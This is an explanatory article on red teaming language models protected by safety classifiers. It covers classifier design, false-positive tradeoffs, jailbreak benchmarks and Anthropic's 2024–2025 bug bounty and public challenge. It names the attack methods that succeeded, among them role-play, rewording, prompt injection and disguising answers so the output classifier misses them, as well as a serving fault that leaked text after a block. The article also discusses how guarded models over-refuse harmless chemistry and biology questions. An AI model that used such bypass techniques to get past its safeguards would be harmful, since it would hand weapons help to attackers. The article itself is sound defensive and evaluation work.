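# Targeted red teaming of language models guarded by safety classifiers

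## Guarded language models and the two ways of testing them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to users' messages. The most capable models can help with professional work in biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of that help would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers therefore train their models to refuse dangerous requests. For the most serious subjects, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some developers add safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category and block it if it does. A guarded model is a language model deployed with such classifiers.

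Guarded models still sometimes fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and new ones keep appearing as developers block the old ones. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. Targeted red teaming looks for failures in one chosen area or component, such as the classifier that detects requests about biological weapons. It aims to find failure patterns, which are recurring conditions under which the guarded model fails. Patterns are more useful for making repairs than a single bad answer, which gives developers little to work on.

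### The layers of a guarded model

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that the main weakness of this method is that it changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities in place. A model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is put in another form.

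The next layer is an input classifier, which reads the request and can block it before the user gets an answer. An output classifier reads what the model writes, and some can cut the answer off partway because they read it as it is being written. Anthropic says that Constitutional Classifiers, the system it built for its Claude models, began with one classifier that saw only the prompt and one that saw only the answer. A third design, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

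The simplest way to build a classifier is to give an ordinary language model written instructions to look for harmful content. This is quick to set up but takes a lot of computation to run on every message. A smaller model trained for the purpose needs less computation per message but takes longer to develop. A linear probe, which applies a simple formula to the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes text, needs the least. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes add almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, and probes may miss cases unlike those in their training data.

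Monitoring is the outermost layer and works more slowly. Staff review conversations that the classifiers have flagged, and analysts search stored logs for misuse that the classifiers missed. The developer can then close an account or, in severe cases, inform the police. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that a user has already read, but it can limit how many more that user gets and help the developer find the kinds of misuse that a classifier misses. It also reduces users' privacy, because it requires storing conversations and sometimes reading them.

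Four layers protect little better than one if they all stop the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of overlap occurs.

### Missed harm and false positives

A classifier can miss harm by letting a harmful request or answer through, or produce a false positive by blocking a harmless one. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more ordinary questions from students, nurses and security engineers. Raising it does the reverse. Some developers deliberately set the threshold low enough to block a band of probably harmless requests, known as a safety margin.

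Catching more harm can mean raising many more false alarms, as results from a related task illustrate. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) compared five automated judges that marked answers as harmful or harmless. The judge that missed the fewest harmful answers (11.4%) also wrongly flagged 75.9% of harmless ones. At the other extreme, a judge that wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless answers missed 84.8% of harmful ones. These were different judges, and they graded answers after the fact without blocking any, but a developer who moves the threshold of a single classifier faces the same kind of tradeoff.

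There are ways to soften the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and allowing harmful ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines an external guard whose continuous score allows a middle band, where the system also checks the answer instead of deciding on the request alone. A better classifier can also reduce both errors at once. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. The study covers the models' own refusals, not those of external guards, but it suggests that a system isn't safe just because it blocks many requests.

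False positive rates also differ between layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that an undefended model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model in front of it, 26% of the prompts went unanswered. Adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the figure to 39%, and in that study the instruction stopped no harmful requests.

Test sets of this kind contain prompts chosen to look suspicious, so refusal rates on them are far higher than in daily use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Even a rate that low matters when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will block about 500 harmless requests, so more than four in five blocked requests will be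 harmless.

### Broad evaluation and targeted red teaming

The two main ways to test a guarded language model are broad evaluation and targeted red teaming. A broad evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts on many topics and reports an average rate, usually the attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as judged by a grader. Targeted red teaming differs from broad evaluation on each of the points below.

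| | Broad evaluation | Targeted red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the system fail across many topics? | Under what conditions does it fail in this one area? |
| Choice of prompts | A list fixed in advance, the same for every system | Prompts that the tester writes during the search |
| Freedom to adapt | Little or none | Wide: each reply can shape the next attempt |
| Result | An average rate, comparable between systems | A failure pattern and how reliably it recurs, or a record of effort that found none |

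The last row shows why reports of targeted tests often contain no percentage. Many of these tests look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each test has its own threshold for "most". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers spent more than 1,700 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an undefended model's. This would still be true if an attack had succeeded on seven. The absence of a success therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold and the number of hours spent.

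### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops shared tests for AI systems, released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel and colleagues gave a system 1,200 unaltered requests covering twelve kinds of hazard and used a language model to judge whether each answer violated the benchmark's safety standard. They then altered every request with each of a fixed set of publicly known jailbreak techniques, gave the altered versions to the same system, and used the same model to judge the answers. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe answers to the unaltered requests minus the share of safe answers to the altered ones. In MLCommons's example, a system that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

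The measured average was very close to that example. Across 39 systems, the safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows that 35 of the 39 systems dropped on a five-grade scale when attacked, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. The safe rate for indiscriminate weapons fell from 79.90% to 56.38%, and in eleven of the twelve categories the drop was within six points of the overall drop.

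Techniques varied much more in their effect than topics did. All but one lowered the safe rate of at least one system by more than 30 points, while the weakest had a negligible effect overall. The benchmark counts every technique equally, so weak techniques, which an attacker would not use, dilute the average. Goel and colleagues state that the score does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

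The judge is another source of doubt. When Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 labelled items altered with the same techniques, it passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. It cannot have had the same error rates on the plain requests, where the reported safe rate was 80%, because a judge that flags 29.7% of harmless answers would report a safe rate of only about 70% even for a perfect system. If those error rates did hold for the attacked requests, a measured safe rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%. Some of the gap between plain and attacked requests, perhaps a large part, may therefore come from the judge grading attacked answers more harshly.

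Later work from MLCommons fits this reading. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) published a method without new scores, on the ground that nobody had yet measured how reliable the judge was for each class of attack. They also write that version 0.5's results did not show users which classes of attack a system resisted, and that a better score might reflect a changed set of attacks instead of a stronger system.

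Version 0.5 of the benchmark covered only single requests in English. MLCommons also limited it to open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and published the results without naming the models. These results probably reflect refusal training more than the classifiers of a guarded model. But a benchmark can test at a scale that no team of human testers could match. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 models across the family of tests that includes this one.

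### The automated study of June 2026

A broad evaluation can include some adaptation if the adaptation is automated. On 15 June 2026 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) published a study of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers fixed a list of 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories. A separate language model tried to obtain an answer to each, and in some campaigns it rewrote its attempt after reading the reply. No human expert took part in the attacks. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) summarises the study's first version, in which a panel of three judge models confirmed the results and the most effective attack succeeded on 11.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5.

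For the revised text, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used five judge models from five companies and counted a success only when at least four agreed. The success rates for the most effective attack fell to 8.5% and 5.0%. One of the three earlier judges had confirmed nearly everything it reviewed, so that panel was weaker than its size suggested.

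Another of Franco's comparisons, which pools two kinds of attack, shows how much the counting rule matters. For the same answers from Opus 4.8, the attack success rate is 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough, 5.76% if four of the five judges must agree, and 1.37% if all five must. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its place in the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

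Adaptation made a large difference. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, attacks that applied fixed alterations succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time against Fable 5. Both models would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used only such attacks.

Fable 5 gave any answer to only 56.1% of the attempts in the pooled comparison, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that each model answered, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage under that attack therefore came from answering less often. Whether that is a merit depends on how many harmless requests it also turns away, which the study did not measure.

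The revision also added a newer model, Fable 5.1, whose pooled rate was 8.19%. Its rate was 45.6% in one subcategory and zero in another. Franco notes that the study did not model output filters or monitoring, so its rates measure the models more than the complete systems around them.

### Equal averages and unequal risk

An average failure rate can hide a pattern in the failures. In an invented example, systems A and B each fail on 10 prompts from the same set of 1,000 harmful prompts, a failure rate of 1%. System A's failures have nothing in common, and it usually refuses new prompts that resemble one of them. System B fails on 10 of the 20 prompts that happen to meet a certain condition and on none of the other 980.

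Getting one harmful answer from System A doesn't help a person get another, so the chance stays near 1% for each request. But someone who discovers System B's condition can write every request to meet it and will succeed about half the time. System B scored 1% only because of how many prompts on the list happened to meet the condition. With 200 such prompts, the score would have been about 10%, and with none it would have been zero. If one prompt per thousand meets the condition, a random list of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt.

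The difference grows when a task needs several answers. Making a dangerous thing usually takes many steps, and a person who lacks expertise may need help with most of them. Say the task takes ten requests, each with the same chance *p* of success, and that the requests are independent. The chance of success on all ten is then *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance per request | Chance on all ten |
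|---|---|
| 1% | effectively zero |
| 50% | about 0.1% |
| 90% | about 35% |

Raising the success rate on each request from 50% to 90%, which is less than double, multiplies the chance of completing the task by more than 350. This is why people who test models in dangerous domains care so much about reliability and rank a jailbreak that works occasionally far below a universal one.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the attacker can benefit when it fails. If a shared pattern makes the ten requests succeed or fail together, the chance of getting all ten can be as high as the chance of getting any one of them. At 50% per request, that is 50% instead of 0.1%. An attacker can also benefit from repeated attempts. Someone who can try each request four times, with an independent 50% chance each time, gets an answer to about 94% of the requests and completes the task about 52% of the time.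 Monitoring that closes an account after a few blocked requests prevents most of those attempts without changing the classifier's error rate.

### The cycle of testing and repair

Targeted red teaming usually runs as a cycle. It begins with choosing an area to test, based on how severe the possible harm is and which layer the developer has reason to doubt. Testers then probe that area. They may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm, a government institute, or members of the public in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting failures. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that their risk estimates err on the side of caution.

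Someone has to confirm each probe that seems to succeed, because a first automated scorer can be unreliable. In one campaign of the Italian study, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the answers that such a scorer had flagged, while in another it upheld 93.8%. Reviewers must also read whole answers, because about a fifth of the confirmed cases in one sample opened like a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the request had sought. Automated graders need checking too, since a grader can be accurate on average but judge one family of attacks poorly, as MLCommons (2026) found while developing its newer method.

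Next, the testers group the confirmed failures and look for the condition they share. For System B, they would vary the ten failed prompts one feature at a time until they found the one that mattered, then write new prompts with that feature to see whether the failure recurred. The developer needs this result to know what to repair. The repair may be new training examples for a classifier, a lower threshold, a change in the input a classifier receives, or more refusal training for the model. Maple and colleagues make the same point for auditors, who need evidence that a repair covers a stable class of attack rather than only individual prompts.

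The retest has to use new prompts. A classifier trained on ten failed prompts will very likely block those ten, but that is almost no evidence that it will block an eleventh. For the same reason, the safety test from which MLCommons drew its requests has one set of prompts for practice and another that stays hidden. The retest should also cover areas that the repair did not target. In Franco's figures, the success rate of one attack on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while the overall rate across the pooled attacks rose from 2.7% to 8.2%. The second round used a different attacking model, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

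The developer's last step is to check for false positives. The easiest way to fix any failure pattern is to block everything that resembles it, but if System B's condition is common in harmless conversation, that fix could harm ordinary users more than the failure did. The developer therefore runs the repaired system on harmless requests from the same area, and on a sample of normal traffic, before choosing the final threshold. Testing then starts again, because testers will look for another way through the changed system.

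### Testing with and without the safeguards

A refusal can mean that the safeguards worked, or that the model could not have given a dangerous answer anyway. To tell these apart, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four possible combinations of results with and without safeguards.

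- Where the model has no dangerous ability and refuses reliably, the risk is small, and it stays small if somebody breaks the safeguards.
- A model without the ability that does answer dangerous requests may still be fit for release, but its developer has a warning about the safeguards on the next, more capable one.
- If the model has the ability and refuses reliably, everything rests on the safeguards. Release through a controlled service may be acceptable, and release of the model's parameters is not.
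- A model that has the ability and also answers needs stronger safeguards before any release.

Someone who tests only the guarded version cannot distinguish the first case from the third, because the model refuses in both. Yet a new jailbreak would be a minor problem in one case and an emergency in the other. Bowen and colleagues argue that tests of the guarded version also give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because no tester can try every jailbreak. Testing the version without safeguards gives an estimate of what an attacker would gain from a complete bypass. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. This estimate can also be too low, because testers may not draw out everything the model can do.

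One objection to testing a model without its safeguards is that jailbreaks tend to damage a model's answers, so the test exaggerates what an attacker would obtain. This objection is less convincing now that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) has found that more capable models lose less of their ability under a jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely published results from both kinds of test. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the most complete exception. Outside evaluators mostly tested the guarded versions, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

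Testers can also test each layer separately. Turning off the input classifier shows what the output classifier catches alone, and turning off both shows how much the refusal training contributes. These tests locate a weakness precisely, but testing the whole system can expose failures that appear only when the layers work together. If a guarded model blocks 99% of a set of harmful requests, and the same model blocks 98% with its classifiers off, the classifiers add one percentage point on those requests. They may still be worth having if they stop jailbreaks that defeat refusal training, but only a test with such jailbreaks can show whether they do.

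## Anthropic's bug bounty and public challenge on its first classifiers, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024 Anthropic asked outsiders to attack safety classifiers it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". No participant found one. In February 2025 Anthropic let the general public attack a similar system, and within a week one team had found a universal jailbreak. The results differ partly because of the classifiers and partly because of how Anthropic ran the two tests.

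### How Anthropic built the classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe training the system from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into forbidden and allowed categories. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of household products and school chemistry. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

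The researchers then used a language model to turn the rules into examples. They chose a helpful-only model, one trained to answer every request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful examples. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. For variety, the researchers translated the examples, reworded them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks, but kept only those that got a real answer to the forbidden question, because training on the rest made the classifiers block too many harmless prompts.

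In one comparison, adding harmless examples written from the allowed categories improved robustness by over 40%. These examples contain no attacks, but they help the classifier distinguish chemistry homework from weapons work. A classifier that confuses the two can avoid false positives only with a threshold so high that it misses harm.

The input classifier checks for forbidden subjects and for attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier does not see the request, so it could miss harm in a coded answer.

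The output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Each training answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the training procedure corrects the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and that label. The simplest estimate to train on is the current score, *s*. In use, though, the highest score so far is what counts, because a stopped answer cannot resume. One brief spike will block a harmless answer however low the later scores are. Training on the highest score from the start proved unstable, since only one token in each answer then receives a correction. The researchers therefore blended the two:

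*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and later from the one that would trigger a block.

In the researchers' comparison, a classifier that generates its verdict as a word, as a language model normally would, was more accurate than one that produces a running score. They still chose the running score for the output classifier because it was simpler to apply to an answer in progress.

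### The private bounty

About 800 people applied to the bounty. Anthropic had one of its own models grade the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and it invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden CBRN questions and a description of the system's architecture, and allowed any jailbreaking technique. The payment for a report rose with the number of questions it answered, up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker without expertise would have no such help in judging an answer.

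The figure of 3,000 hours in the paper's abstract is the low end of an estimate. The researchers divided the usage logs into time slots and counted the slots in which each participant sent a request. They chose the slot length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The resulting estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, so the true total could be lower.

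Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed those that were inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model, but none answered all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

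At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. The choice of questions therefore had a large effect on the result, and someone might have found a universal jailbreak if all ten had been easy. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### Grading detail with a rubric

The researchers wrote a rubric for each question to measure "half the detail". They took five answers from the helpful-only model and had a language model list the key facts in each, grouped by topic. They then merged the five lists, keeping the facts that recurred. An answer earned one point for each topic on which it contained at least one expected fact.

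The helpful-only model's answers usually covered about two thirds of the merged list, since no single answer contained everything. The pass mark was half of the model's average score, rounded up. If a rubric has 12 topics and the helpful-only model covers eight on average, an answer passes with four, even though it misses two thirds of the topics.

A rubric of this kind counts facts without checking whether they form something a person could use. Some participants benefited from this by rewording a question until it looked harmless, and others by drawing out very long answers that touched on many topics. The researchers read high-scoring answers themselves and found that many contained the expected terms but too little context to act on. They concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguards.

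That conclusion favors Anthropic, but it has some independent support. Well-known universal jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful purpose of a request work on models without classifiers, and none of them were among the successful attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the grading could also err in the other direction. A short answer containing the one fact an attacker lacked would earn a single point and fail.

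The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with different layers switched on.

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier did most of the blocking, and refusal training stopped few of these prompts. The 16% in the top row is surprisingly low for a model that never refuses. The researchers think participants often changed a question's meaning so much to get it past the classifiers that even this model did not answer the original question.

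### A fault in the deployment

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but the surrounding software had not stopped the answer. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, or roughly 100 English words.

A test of the classifier alone, on stored answers, would have counted every one of these cases as a successful block. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already classified the answers correctly. The fault was in the serving software, and it was discovered only because people were attacking the whole system as a user would encounter it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teaming should cover the infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

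They left the case out of their count of universal jailbreaks, which is reasonable for judging how good the classifiers were. But the reason the text got through makes no difference to the person reading it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is closer to this second view, since the company accepts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. The report also describes a period when the output classifiers are down and harmful requests get answers as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, "although worse".

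Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a much larger gap of this sort, in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover conversations with its contractors for 11 months. Contractors are a narrower group than the public, so the exposure was smaller than the figure of 133 million suggests. Red teaming the classifiers could not have found this gap, because the testers were attacking a system with the classifiers running.

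### What the private bounty left uncertain

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had chosen robustness over convenience when it designed the classifiers and set their thresholds, but no company could run a general assistant that refuses nearly half of its users' requests. A system that strict will also stop many jailbreaks simply because it blocks so much of everything. The bounty was therefore evidence that classifiers could resist a long attack while refusing a very large share of requests, but it left open whether they could do so at an acceptable refusal rate.

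The payment rules also limited the test, because participants earned their reward for an answer once it was half as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and so had little reason to improve it further. The results under the stricter standard may therefore understate what the same people could have obtained. Sharma and colleagues add that their participants were only a subset of possible attackers, and that a chatbot with a fixed list of questions is only one setting in which people use a model.

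The researchers also tried to estimate how much uplift their results implied. They imagined a scientific process in which every step must succeed, and assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best participant had answered six of the ten questions under the stricter standard, so they gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step and a 40% chance of getting half. The attacker's chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 with the helpful-only model.

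| Steps in the process | Chance with helpful-only model | Chance with guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7% | about 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues sampled outcomes from the model and report a reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. They call the calculation illustrative, and readers should not rely on it much because, as the table shows, the size of the reduction depends mainly on the number of steps, which they chose. In the model, the attacker also gets only one attempt at each step. The researchers concede that real non-experts could probably recover from some mistakes by asking further questions, and the more often that works, the smaller the reduction.

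### The revised classifiers

Anthropic then built a version that was practical to run. The new classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers also greatly expanded the list of allowed categories and set new thresholds.

The researchers tested this version with automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks combined published jailbreaks, methods from Anthropic's red teaming, and changes to the text such as translation. The researchers discarded any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques not found in the classifiers' training data.

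The guarded model refused over 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. This test was harder on the classifiers than the bounty because an attack counted as successful even if the answer had only about a quarter of the detail in the helpful-only model's answer.

Those figures are based on complete answers, but users see an answer as it is generated, so some harmful text could reach them before the classifier stops it. The researchers checked this on 10,000 answers, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took the answers that only the output classifier had blocked, cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it, and found that 117 were already harmful. Those 117 are 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system did not block.

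The classifiers raised refusals in normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million requests. This estimate is based on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounted to about 19 refusals. Anthropic noted in its February 2025 announcement that the increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of 5,000 is too small to measure such a low rate precisely.

The overall figure also depends on the subject of the conversation and on the breadth of the rules.

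| Classifiers | Traffic | Refusals | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, CBRN rules | Claude.ai | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Revised, CBRN rules | Claude.ai | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Revised, chemical weapons rules | Claude.ai | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 3,800 |
| Revised, chemical weapons rules | Chemistry conversations | 3.4 points more than without classifiers | 34,000 |

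The classifiers blocked people who talked about chemistry about nine times as often as users in general. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So even when wrongful blocks are rare on average, they mostly affect working scientists and advanced students. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

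The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from processing requests, because the average request in the researchers' sample, including the earlier conversation and any documents, was 19,323 tokens long, while the average answer was 607. The researchers also tried making classifiers by giving a larger model written instructions, but these used more computation and let more jailbreaks through.

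### The public challenge of February 2025

The participants in the private bounty had not specifically attacked the revised classifiers, so from 3 to 10 February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and the participant then saw whether the answer was detailed enough. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

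Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, counting only people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, and they held more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours.

No team passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the bounty platform, reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks each. Anthropic judged the one jailbreak borderline because it required feeding the model parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

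The most successful methods included role-play, rewording, prompt injection (slipping instructions to the model into other text), and disguising the answer so that the output classifier did not recognise its content. Disguised answers are the clearest failure pattern. Anthropic had foreseen that an output classifier reading only the answer could miss this kind of harm, and had trained the input classifier to compensate, but this only partly worked. Its later redesign uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation.

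According to Anthropic's later analysis, each winner spent at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three hours of active effort for the eighth. On the sixth question, they used the grader at least 40 times. So even a universal jailbreak had to be adapted to new questions, which would have been harder without a grader.

Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks yielded poorer answers than a helpful-only model. On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only model's score, and on the other it scored slightly higher than that model. But participants moved on to the next level as soon as they passed, and on six of the eight questions their average score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The scores therefore reflect where participants stopped more than how much the jailbreaks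 could have extracted, and Anthropic itself says that stopping at the pass mark probably explains much of the gap.

The grader made some mistakes too. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic reviewed the grading and concluded that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but failed the eighth. Errors on this scale could have delayed some participants but do not affect the main result.

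### Comparing the two results

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, one per level |
| Testers | 183 active, after selection | 339 who passed a level, from 13,960 who tried |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 by the 339 |
| Feedback | One resubmission per report | Repeated, from an automated grader |
| Result | No report answered all ten | Four teams answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |

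Anthropic may have weakened its classifiers when it made them practical, since a system that refuses 44% of traffic should be harder to break than one that refuses very little. But the public challenge also offered much more feedback and covered a narrower subject than the bug bounty, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated using the published results.

Chance alone could also account for much of the difference. In the public challenge, one of the 339 teams or individuals who passed a level found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 active testers in the private bounty had had the same one-in-339 chance, there would have been about a 58% chance that none of them found one. Counting by hours instead, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would have been about 28%. These are rough calculations from a single success, and the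 two groups of testers differed, but they show that the private result was compatible with a system no stronger than the one later broken in the public challenge.

Active testers in the private bounty spent an average of about 26 hours on it, while the fastest winner of the public challenge needed an estimated 33. Some private testers surely worked much longer than average, but many probably stopped before putting in the time that success seems to take.

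Anthropic gives two reasons why the public challenge was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they were found.

The argument about the grader is strong, especially for attackers without expertise. The other argument depends on how well monitoring works in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over stored conversations to find jailbreaks in use. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had since given this measure a lower priority because the results had not been "actionable enough". It kept other ways of learning about jailbreaks, including paid searches of criminal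 forums and the bug bounty.

### Retraining on the results

Anthropic also used prompts from the private bounty to train a new classifier. It split about 16,000 of them into two halves by date, had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and trained the classifier on these. In tests on the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could add days.

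The later prompts were new to the classifier, as a fair retest requires. But both halves came from the same people attacking the same system, and many testers probably kept refining the same ideas. The result shows that Anthropic can quickly block variations on a known attack, but it is much weaker evidence about a new kind of attack. Anthropic expects that blocking one would take weeks or months and perhaps a different design. The retraining also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

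When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide how much protection was enough. It activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make CBRN weapons. It aimed these measures at long, multi-step weapons work.

The classifiers for that release blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system the bounty had tested. But Anthropic warned that neither the bounty nor the public challenge guaranteed the strength of the deployed system. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false positives. It expected powerful, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Its case for releasing the model therefore depended on both making such jailbreaks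 rare and finding and fixing them quickly.

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak helped novices. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. One group had only the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the others, and the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group.

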